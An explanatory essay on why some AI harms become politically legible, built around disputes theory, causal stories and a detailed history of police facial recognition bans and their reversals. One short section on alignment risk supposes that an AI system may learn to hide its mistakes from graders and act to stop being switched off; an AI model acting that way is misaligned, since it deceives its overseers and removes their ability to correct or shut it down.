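# Which AI harms become politically legible and which stay unaddressed

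## What makes a harm politically legible

Artificial intelligence (AI) and older automated systems can point police to the wrong suspect, cut off a family's benefits or help someone fake an intimate picture of a classmate. Governments act quickly on some of these harms and leave others alone, and the size of the harm explains only part of the difference. Political legibility is the degree to which the public and lawmakers can recognise a harm as a wrong with victims, a responsible party and a possible remedy. Most of the thinking behind the term comes from sociologists of law, political scientists and moral philosophers who, long before modern AI, were asking how private troubles become public problems.

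Suppose police run a blurry still from a shop's security camera through face recognition software, the software returns the wrong man, and officers arrest him at home in front of his family. He knows that something happened to him and when it happened. A lawyer can ask for the police file, a reporter can photograph him, and a city councillor who hears the story can respond the same week by proposing that the police stop using the software.

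Now suppose that a woman applies for forty jobs online. Several of the employers use the same screening software, which ranks her last every time because of a two-year gap in her work history. She gets polite rejections, or silence, and probably concludes that the job market is bad. Her financial loss may well exceed his, and thousands of other applicants may suffer the same loss. But she can't tell a reporter what happened because she doesn't know that the software ranked her last.

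### What the term covers

A harm can be severe but hard to see, like the applicant's, or minor but vivid. News coverage can lead people to confuse severity with legibility. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on an OECD study of media-reported AI incidents, which found rising coverage of synthetic media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs. Coverage varies widely between themes and over time. It can be an early sign of what policymakers will focus on, but it does not fully measure damage, and systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited.

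Alarm can also exceed the actual damage. Some sociologists study social problems through the claims people make about them, and they have documented many such cases. Joel Best and Brian Monahan, who wrote a textbook in that tradition, compare current utopian and catastrophic forecasts about AI with earlier technology panics in W. W. Norton's public workshop *Problem or Panacea?* (2025).

Public concern is also distinct from legibility. Most people in a country may tell pollsters that AI worries them without having a particular victim, culprit or policy in mind, and legislators can do little with such general worry. Nor does a law prove that a harm is legible, since regulators sometimes write detailed rules for harms that few voters could describe. Strong opposition can delay a law for years even when everyone can describe the harm.

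Political legibility concerns how well citizens and their representatives can see an injury. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" in the opposite direction in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), for how well a state can see its society. Surnames, land registers and standard measures let officials see villagers well enough to tax and conscript them. A government can see its people clearly in this sense while they see almost nothing of the injuries that political legibility concerns.

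North Carolina is a current example. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. They distinguish "procedural visibility", where an instrument lets the state see which AI systems it runs and who answers for them, from "public contestability", where an affected person can learn of a system's role, challenge the decision and get it corrected. North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom the systems may affect, but the policy that imposes the duty to notify expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it. Someone who loses public assistance can still use the ordinary appeal process of a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but Gaikwad and colleagues could not find any AI-specific right to know that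 software had played a part.

### Harms and wrongs

The definition requires people to recognise a wrong, not just a harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined a harm as a setback to a person's interests, and an interest as anything the person has a stake in. Wronging people means treating them in an unjust and morally indefensible way. Feinberg thought that almost all wrongs do some harm, but that many harms wrong nobody.

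*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) gives examples of software that harms people without wronging them, and of the reverse. An employer's system may correctly select a worker for a layoff that the firm has good reason to make. The worker loses a livelihood, but nobody has wronged him. Software that sets a cancer patient's radiation dose also causes physical damage in the course of proper treatment. In the example of a wrong without a harm, Company A's algorithm rejects a job seeker because she belongs to a protected class, but she never wanted to work there and gladly accepts an offer from Company B. On the paper's account, Company A has wronged her without setting back any of her interests.

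A wrong violates what someone owes the victim and gives the victim a claim against them, which a harm alone may not. An earthquake can't wrong anyone, as Diberardino and colleagues put it, but a building's collapse in an earthquake can be a wrong if the construction was shoddy. In politics, people who describe their loss as misfortune can ask for sympathy and perhaps relief, while people who describe it as a wrong can ask someone to answer for it. Diberardino and colleagues worry that writers on AI who use "harm" for both understate the duties of companies and regulators.

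The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that regulators look mainly at the policy a system embeds, including how it shifts resources and respect among people, and put less weight on whether it violates someone's right to privacy or nondiscrimination. For example, marking down the woman with the gap in her work history may be a bad way to hand out jobs even if it violates none of her rights. But her case also shows a political drawback of this approach, because a complaint about a bad ranking policy has no obvious plaintiff. Advice that suits a well-staffed regulator may leave a campaigner with very little to say.

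### From injury to law

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) is the best-known account of how an injury becomes a complaint. It argues that law and society scholars had spent too much time studying courts and too little studying what happens before anyone reaches one. It begins with an injury that the injured person has not noticed and follows it through three changes.

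They call the first change naming, when people tell themselves that an experience has injured them. Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they began to see their condition as a problem. Blaming follows when the worker holds the employer or the insulation's manufacturer at fault. The worker must feel wronged and believe that something might be done, however unlikely, so grumbling about the weather or inflation doesn't count. Claiming means taking the grievance to the party responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses or stalls, there is a dispute.

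Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and Felstiner and colleagues say most drop out at the early steps. People don't notice the injury, or they blame nobody for it, or they complain to their families but never to the company. They suggest that naming, which means recognizing the injury, may matter more than any later step. They imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have cancer and don't know it. Who finds out may depend on class, schooling, work and social networks, and on what the people responsible for the radiation choose to disclose.

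The claim that most attrition happens early is plausible but not well measured. Researchers can count lawsuits and survey people about their grievances, but they can't easily count injuries that the injured people haven't noticed, whether from asbestos or hiring software. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a critique of this line of research, points out that many unperceived injuries will never be recorded and that the three stages blur into one another.

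Gaikwad and colleagues trace recent US federal policy, which shows how a government can widen or narrow the first step. In December 2020 the government required agencies to inventory their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and the opt-out. A right of appeal without notice mostly helps people who already suspect that AI was involved. Felstiner and colleagues similarly worried that cheaper courts and free legal services might add to the advantages of people who had already got as far as a dispute.

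Their scheme follows individuals, but legislation takes several more steps. First, separate grievances have to become a public problem, which happens when people who have never met describe their troubles in the same terms and expect officials to respond. Then the problem has to reach the agenda, the short list of matters officials are seriously considering. After that, a legislature has to pass a statute, and somebody has to enforce it. The applicant's case could end at any of these points.

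| Step | How the low-ranked applicant's case could end there |
|---|---|
| Naming | She puts the rejections down to a bad job market and never learns that software ranked her. |
| Blaming | She suspects the software but can't tell whether the employer, the vendor or her own CV is at fault. |
| Claiming | She complains to friends, or writes to an employer who doesn't answer. |
| Public problem | Thousands have the same grievance, but nobody collects the cases or gives them a name. |
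| Agenda | A legislator hears about it during a month of louder news. |
| Statute | A bill gets one hearing and then sits in committee. |
| Enforcement | The law passes, but only an understaffed agency can invoke it. |

The last rows have real examples. When Gaikwad and colleagues closed their records in September 2026, two North Carolina bills with enforcement provisions had not moved since 2025, though legislators had not voted either down. One would let victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) sue. On enforcement, Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Public attention is limited, so many problems never reach the agenda. Sometimes this is because powerful people prefer it that way, which political scientists call a nondecision.

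The order is also looser than a table suggests. Other people can name a harm on behalf of those who suffer it. Patients in one large American hospital system could not have known that the program choosing people for extra care used the cost of their care to estimate how sick they were, or that this disadvantaged Black patients. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer discovered this in an analysis that Diberardino and colleagues discuss. A statute can also help people name a past harm, since those who learn that something is now illegal may reconsider what happened to them.

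### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that political fights over a problem are largely fights over the story of its cause. She sorted these stories into four types, including accidental, intentional and inadvertent causes, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives examples of each. Accidental causes are matters of nature or luck, such as hurricanes. Intentional causes involve someone who knowingly did harm, such as cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. Inadvertent causes are the unintended results of deliberate action, such as an American school law that was meant to close achievement gaps and ended up encouraging teachers to teach to the test. Stone also counted carelessness as an inadvertent cause, so negligence belongs in this type.

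Stone's remaining type, the mechanical cause, covers things with no will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". The phrase closely fits machine learning, though she wasn't writing about it. A mechanical story can also divide blame so widely that little falls on any one party. In 2018 Hawaii sent residents and tourists a false warning of an incoming missile. Human error had set off the alert, and officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

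Claimants, the people or groups who publicly demand a remedy, have good reason to argue that a harm was not an accident. If nobody caused the loss, the most they can ask for is relief. If someone was negligent, that person could have prevented it and can be made to pay or take more care. If someone intended it, that person can be punished. The accused have reason to present the harm as an accident. After a wrongful arrest, the police may blame a glitch, while the arrested man's lawyer will try to show that the department knew how often the software erred and relied on it anyway. Stone called these conflicts "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*).

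A causal story may settle who is at fault and still leave the remedy open. *Measles, Media and Memory* examines how journalists covered measles after the vaccine arrived. The coverage moved almost exactly along Stone's line from accident to inadvertence to intent. Reporters first treated measles as an accident of nature. Later they blamed parents who didn't understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without foreseeing the result, and in the end they blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone had associated stories of intent with conservatives and stories of inadvertence with liberals. Yet as the stories shifted towards intent, vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role and wider local powers to require the shots.

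Gaikwad and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in AI policy, starting from Stone's view that stories of intentional harm are the easiest to turn into law. The one AI-specific remedy they found in force in North Carolina fits this view. A 2024 law makes it a felony to create, distribute or possess AI-generated sexual imagery of identifiable minors, and people depicted in realistic AI-made private images can sue for damages and for the destruction of the image. The state's 2026 AI plan, by contrast, describes the danger of AI in welfare offices as a risk to "the integrity of benefits eligibility determinations", without mentioning harm to the people those determinations affect.

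The agency that runs a benefits system is easy to identify, and one of the stalled bills would regulate AI developers without accusing them of intending harm. Neither intent nor a known culprit can explain the pattern alone, and the paper rightly presents it only as a description of one state's record.

### Who owns the problem

For a harm to become politically legible, someone has to keep explaining what causes it. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield, in *The culture of public problems* (1981), used "ownership" of a public problem to mean the power to define it publicly and get that definition lastingly accepted. His example was drinking and driving. Road deaths could be blamed on car design, road design, or towns where nobody can get home from a bar without driving. American institutions blamed the drunk driver as a person of bad character who deserved punishment, which drew attention away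 from carmakers and planners.

A Californian mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers in 1980 after a driver killed her daughter, and the group is the standard example of a movement taking ownership of a problem. The Communication Initiative, a development network, summarises an account in which hardly anyone saw drinking and driving as a major social problem before then. That seems too strong, since Gusfield was already writing about the safety researchers and authorities who worked on it. The group took over a problem that already had owners, and it brought identifiable victims to the cause.

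Ownership depends on who takes part in policymaking, and the people affected by AI are often underrepresented. Kentucky's legislative task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, among others. One member of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that "there were no community voices, no activists", and another heard more from a vendor than from constituents. A company with a contract at stake will send someone to every meeting, but job applicants who each lose a little without knowing it will not. Gaikwad and colleagues have no record of who lobbied for the state's deepfake provisions, so they can show that representation and the law occurred together but not that representation produced the law.

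### Six features of a legible harm

Six features recur in this work often enough to be worth testing against cases:

- An identifiable victim, whom a reporter can interview or a statute can describe. Naming depends on it.
- An identifiable culprit. Without one, blaming stops at complaints about the weather.
- A short causal chain, so that a person with no training can follow how the conduct led to the injury. Long chains leave room for stories of accident.
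- A datable event. An arrest has a date and a slowly worsening job market doesn't. When the event is sudden and widely reported, political scientists speak of a focusing event.
- Organised claimants, who own the problem and keep pressing after the news has moved on.
- A legal hook, meaning an existing law, right or agency to which the complaint can be attached. North Carolina already had a private-images statute, which legislators could extend to AI-made pictures.

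This list combines ideas from research on disputes, causal stories and public problems, and no single author proposes it. Nobody has shown that a harm needs all six features, or how many are enough. The features also overlap, since one wrongful arrest supplies a victim, a culprit and a date. The list leaves out money and party politics, either of which can stop a bill even when the harm is legible. Its usefulness depends on how well it fits what governments have done about police face recognition, automated trading, content moderation, and the chatbots, deepfakes and data centres of the past two years.

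### Alignment risk

A harder case is alignment risk, the risk that capable AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, and resist or escape correction. Developers don't write a modern AI system's aims into it directly. They train it towards behaviour that scores well, and it may pick up aims slightly different from the ones they had in mind. For instance, a system that learns to please its graders may also learn to hide its mistakes from them. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one with control over computers, money or the building of its successors could do irreversible damage. It might also act to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't reach its aim once it is off. Alignment risk doesn't require the system to hate people or be conscious. It doesn't include a criminal using an obedient AI to commit fraud, or a face recognition program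 misidentifying someone.

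## Moral framing: facial recognition and the bans on it

Police face recognition is the clearest case so far of a software fault that lawmakers came to treat as a moral wrong. By 2012, researchers had published evidence that the software made more mistakes on women, Black people and young adults, but for years only researchers took up the issue. Between May 2019 and February 2021, sixteen American cities banned their police from using face recognition.

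A frame is a way of describing a situation that defines what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. A technical frame treats a false face recognition match as a malfunction for specialists to correct, perhaps with more varied training photographs, while a moral frame treats it as a wrong that a police department does to someone. Campaigners moved face recognition into the moral frame largely by using measurements.

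Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list from another photograph, and scores how similar they are. If the score reaches a threshold the operator set, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. A lower threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but police looking for a suspect compare one picture with a whole database, so a false positive has many more chances to occur.

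### Measuring whom the software fails

In the best-known measurement, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, rather than whose face it is. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the two existing sets of test photographs they examined, so a product could fail on darker faces and still score well. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and they counted the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker.

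The table gives the share of faces, in percent, that each product got wrong.

| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have quoted its overall accuracy figure in good faith, even though darker women made up 21 percent of the portraits and at least 61 percent of each product's mistakes. Some of the African parliaments had published poorer pictures, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone. The gap remained, although those portraits were of good quality and showed both lighter and darker people. Splitting the results by skin type and sex also put them in terms close to those of discrimination law, which a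 single accuracy figure doesn't do.

A few months later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, ran a cheaper test, costing $12.33, on people legislators knew personally. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of colour, including John Lewis, a veteran of the civil-rights movement, though people of colour made up 20 percent of Congress.

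The ACLU's Rekognition test was weak as a measurement. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches is about eleven people, where a proportional spread would have given five or six. The ACLU also used Rekognition's default threshold. Amazon replied that police should set a stricter one, but a police department gets the default unless someone changes it. The test was still politically shrewd, because it gave lawmakers a personal reason to care about false matches.

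In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a test of 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. On the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. On American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. *New NIST Study Evaluates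 Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), a summary of the research, reports that Black women had higher false positive rates in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, the test closest to police work.

Grother and colleagues also reported findings the industry could use. Some developers had submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. The NIST team complained that people had widely cited two studies of gender classification, including *Gender Shades*, as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. In 2019, for example, the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* reported the *Gender Shades* figures as the failings of "face recognition software players". The campaign's claims about face recognition therefore went beyond its best-known evidence. NIST's results then supported the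 general claim for most algorithms, but not all.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, answered that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group. An algorithm can stay below 1 percent for every group and still have a hundredfold gap between groups, for example if its rates are one in ten thousand and one in a million. At the higher rate, a search of a million faces would return about a hundred wrong candidates.

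A technical point in the NIST report complicates the moral frame. In an investigation, police can set the match threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the picture. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces false positives, so racial gaps in the software's false positive rate become irrelevant. The outcome depends on the officer who reviews the candidates and what that officer does next.

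### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief took five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned a possible match with the expired driving licence of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, detectives put his picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who hadn't been in the shop and had seen the thief only in the same video. The contractor chose Williams. A detective then applied for a warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was.

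Police arrested Williams on his front lawn in January 2020 while his wife and daughters, aged two and five, watched. They held him for about thirty hours. They hadn't asked whether he had an alibi, but he had been leaving work in a town 40 minutes away at the time of the crime. *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (KPBS, 2020), an NPR report, quotes civil-rights experts who call him the first American known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match.

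Robert Williams learned only by luck that facial recognition had led to his arrest. When he held the shop's picture of the suspect next to his own face, an officer remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* (2020) argues that without the remark he would probably never have known that software was involved. Felstiner and colleagues called this first step toward a dispute "naming". Most people in his position can't take it because police rarely tell them that facial recognition was used.

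Undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, used face recognition in 2015 to help identify Willie Allen Lynch, a Black man, as the person who had sold them $50 worth of crack cocaine. His lawyer learned of the search eight days before the trial, and the court refused to order prosecutors to hand over the other possible matches the software had returned. An appeal court upheld that ruling because Lynch had not shown that the documents would probably have changed the result, and the ABA Journal reported in 2019 that he was serving eight years. His complaint about secrecy was at least as serious as Williams's, and perhaps more so because he was in prison, but he never became a symbol of the issue. Williams was plainly innocent, had no criminal record and had been at work. The list of six features should probably include a sympathetic victim.

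When the ACLU publicised Williams's case in June 2020, the county prosecutor apologised. The Detroit police said they now used face recognition only on still photographs and only for violent crimes. Williams sued in 2021. By the time he settled in June 2024, for $300,000, two more people had accused the same department of false arrests through face recognition, one of them a woman who was eight months pregnant. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one, and must review their cases from 2017 to 2023. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) quotes Williams as welcoming the safeguards, though he would have preferred that the police "not use it at all".

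### San Francisco's ordinance

Williams's arrest can't explain the first ban, because San Francisco passed it seven months earlier. The victim in that city's debate was Denise Green. An automated licence-plate reader misidentified her Lexus as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 to settle the lawsuits. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance to her case, which led officials to worry about surveillance technology in general.

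The city's Board of Supervisors first approved the ordinance by eight votes to one on 14 May 2019, with two supporters absent. News reports usually give that count, but the final vote on 4 June, after amendments, was ten to one. The ordinance became law without Mayor London Breed's signature.

The ordinance, an amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), covers all surveillance technology the city uses. A department that wants plate readers, gunshot detectors or phone trackers must publish an impact report and win the Board's approval for a written policy. The ordinance is stricter about face recognition, making it unlawful for a city department to obtain, keep, access or use the technology or any information that comes from it. A department that receives such information by accident doesn't break the law if it never asked for it and logs the event.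 The Board's stated findings are moral, including that the technology will "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live without constant government monitoring.

The ban left large gaps. Private companies and individuals could keep using face recognition, and police could still use footage from private cameras. The ban didn't apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt themselves when investigating or prosecuting by certifying in writing that they needed a particular technology.

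Six months later the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to let departments keep products with built-in face recognition, such as a phone that unlocks when it sees its owner, as long as nobody used the feature. The amendment also narrowed the ban to face recognition on city-issued software and devices, which could be read as exempting searches that another agency runs on its own system.

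Critics of the ban mostly wanted rules instead. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for safeguards and said face recognition could help police find suspects and missing people more quickly. Frank Noto of the community group Stop Crime SF preferred a temporary moratorium, arguing that a permanent ban would rule out using the technology to find a kidnapped child or a lost person with dementia. Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* also reports that Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed banning real-time use, limiting databases to people wanted for violent crimes, and requiring a 95 percent confidence threshold for every demographic group.

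### Why cities moved before Congress

Members of both parties voiced concern about facial recognition at House hearings in 2019, but no bill was close to passing. A city council, by contrast, could act with a simple majority, only had to regulate its own departments, and faced fewer organised opponents. Munira Mohammed of the ACLU of Minnesota told Vice that the police lobby was especially powerful in state legislatures, which pushed campaigners towards the cities.

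Existing surveillance laws provided a framework for the bans. In 2018, Berkeley's council unanimously adopted an ordinance requiring the city to justify each new surveillance technology and get the council's permission to acquire it. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) records that San Francisco modelled its law on this one and added a ban on face recognition, which Berkeley then set out to copy. Five other municipalities in Northern California had similar rules. A council that already had to approve each new technology needed only a short clause to ban one. San Francisco's ban takes up one subsection of a 22-page ordinance.

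Organised groups used this moral framing to campaign for San Francisco's ban. A lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California helped draft the ordinance, and 25 privacy, civil-rights and justice groups wrote to city officials in support. The coalition also included groups for immigrants, LGBTQ people and homeless people, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. Many of these people had reason to fear police databases before anyone measured facial recognition's error rates. There was little local opposition to the ban.

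Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June 2019 and Oakland in July. Four more cities, all in California or Massachusetts, passed bans by the end of the year. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the country. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced that they would stop selling face recognition to police, though smaller firms held most of the large contracts. Boston passed a ban that summer, as did cities in Mississippi and Maine. Portland, Oregon, went further and restricted many private uses. Minneapolis voted unanimously for a ban in February 2021. Mohammed told Vice that without the protests it would have been harder to persuade the city's average middle-aged white resident.

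The protests had no direct connection with software, since no algorithm identified George Floyd. But they made police misconduct a political subject, and the campaign against face recognition could benefit because it had already described the technology as police misconduct. A focusing event can help a related cause in this way, but the cause is then vulnerable when attention moves on. Organisers told Vice that momentum faded quickly without a tragedy or direct evidence of harm to local people. In New Orleans, they had to persuade a councillor who hoped surveillance tools would help stop illegal rubbish dumping in her district.

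### Virginia, New Orleans and the victims of crime

Two of the bans lasted less than two years. In December 2020 the New Orleans council voted six to none to forbid police to use face recognition. In July 2022 it voted four to two to let officers use the software, with a superior's permission, to investigate murder, rape, kidnapping, robbery and other violent crimes. Virginia barred local police from using it from July 2021 unless the legislature expressly allowed it, then passed a law in March 2022 allowing it in many situations. Metz, in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they’re not so sure*, describes both reversals and a third retreat in California, where the state senate let a temporary ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire.

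Homicides in New Orleans had declined from 2016 to 2019 and then risen. Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed a tool to "help take dangerous criminals off our streets". Her argument is also a moral frame, with victims who are easy to picture, culprits whom few people defend and a remedy the police can use at once. Councillor Lesli Harris, who voted no, said that as a woman of colour she found it hard to support software that studies had found less accurate on people like her. Both sides spoke for people who might be harmed, but the city had many families of murder victims and few people who knew that software had misidentified them.

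This is evidence against a simple rule that moral framing wins. A moral frame gets a harm onto the agenda, but the same voters may then hear a second frame. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Metz that American politics swings between fear of government surveillance and fear of crime. Crime may not be the whole explanation, since Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* also points to increased lobbying by the software's developers. Virginia's ban had never covered the state police, who could run searches for local forces, so the senator behind the 2022 law could argue that it added rules where there had been a loophole.

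Public opinion did little to protect the bans. Surveys that Vice cites found that about half of Americans trusted police to use face recognition, though many respondents were mistaken about its accuracy. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 46 percent of US adults thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and 27 percent weren't sure. The bans came from organised minorities working with friendly councils. Support for rules short of a ban seems to have been easier to maintain. In July 2022, Harris and two colleagues failed to add requirements for court approval and monthly reports to the New Orleans ordinance. They later proposed quarterly reports without court approval, and that version passed.

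Bans that survived didn't always stop the searches. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reviewed 17 bans and found police who said they could still use the technology. A 2024 *Washington Post* investigation found that San Francisco police had made at least five requests for face searches, all without success, to police in neighbouring Daly City and to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves police forces across the region. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 such requests to other agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. New Orleans police used a privately run face recognition network until 2025. Shortly before the *Post* published a story about it, the department said it would suspend this use. The Marshall Project (2025) quotes the city's chief public defender, who said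 that a private operator isn't subject to the guardrails on police and prosecutors. Supporters credited the network with part of a sharp fall in crime.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union based its ban on rights and made exceptions for public safety. Since February 2025, its AI Act of 2024 has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, which means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. Police may still use live identification to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find people suspected of listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law permitting these uses, and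 a judge or an independent authority must approve each one, in advance unless the case is urgent.

These exceptions closely match the arguments that defeated the ban in New Orleans, but European legislators heard those arguments before passing their law. The law may be more stable as a result, but it prohibits less. The Act allows searches of recorded footage, the kind that led police to Williams, but classes them as high-risk and attaches safeguards.

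Britain has no statute on police face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force changed its policies and later resumed using it. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework while planning wider use, including a trial at ports reported by Biometric Update. In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on police use. San Francisco's ban is still in its Administrative Code, although the other oversight rules in the same chapter no longer apply to the police department's public safety cameras and drones.

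### A more accurate system

The legal scholar Julia Powles has argued that the preoccupation with bias in AI is a diversion. If the complaint is that software fails on Black faces, the obvious remedy is to make it more accurate, which avoids the question of whether police should be searching faces at all. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a split among reformers between those who think better mathematics can remove the prejudice and those who want AI kept out of some decisions altogether. Most large technology companies took the first view.

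There is good evidence for her worry. Buolamwini and Gebru recommended more inclusive test data, and said that mechanisms for consent and redress also mattered but lay outside their study. Virginia's 2022 law requires software that NIST has rated at least 98 percent accurate across all demographic groups. Feeney had proposed something similar three years earlier as an alternative to San Francisco's ban. The legislature turned the civil-rights complaint into a purchasing specification, and the specification is not very precise. Grother and colleagues had warned that accuracy means little unless the tester reports false positives and false negatives separately, at the threshold the operator will use. If a search always returns 50 candidates, however poorly they match, the 98 percent figure is almost no help in judging the risk to an innocent person in the database.

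*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys critiques of technical fairness fixes from philosophy, law, feminist studies and other fields. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) argues that concern about bias should draw on what sociologists know about how societies reproduce inequality. On this view, an unbiased system used by a police force that treats people unequally can still lead to unequal arrests.

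Campaigners had recognised that accurate facial recognition could also be harmful. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, said on the day of San Francisco's first vote that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". The ACLU made the same point in its account of the Williams arrest, imagining a perfectly accurate algorithm that identifies Williams at a protest the government dislikes. San Francisco's ordinance cited constant monitoring as well as racial injustice, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't remove the case for the ban.

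The practical reply to Powles is that the argument about monitoring is much harder to make politically legible. Everyone police might watch loses a little privacy, but hardly any of them can show a reporter what they lost. Campaigners against bias can point to victims, use discrimination law and work with organisations that have fought police misconduct for decades. Few councils would have debated a ban without the bias argument. But campaigners were drawing attention with an argument that better software could weaken, and in Virginia that happened within a year. In New Orleans, crime defeated the ban, though Harris still defended it on grounds of bias.

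### Licence-plate cameras in 2026

The largest recent fights over police cameras concern automated licence-plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles, record each plate with the time and place, and let police search the records later. The readers identify cars, not faces, so the demographic error rates that NIST measured don't apply to them. Flock, a startup that sells these cameras to police, has become the main target.

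On 21 October 2026, a San Diego council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock's plate readers. The change needed the full council's approval, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). The council voted against the cameras on 16 November, after a public meeting (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*).

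Fresno, by contrast, chose to keep using plate readers. After residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year, the council voted unanimously on 3 December to replace its Flock cameras with 88 plate readers from a competitor, Axon, as part of a deal worth about $26.6 million. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reports that the objectors were just as worried about Axon's product. Councillor Mike Karbassi said he could not take away a tool that police had long used to solve crimes, "especially violent crimes", and that he didn't want the consequences on his conscience. The Axon cameras can't go live until the council votes on rules for their use.

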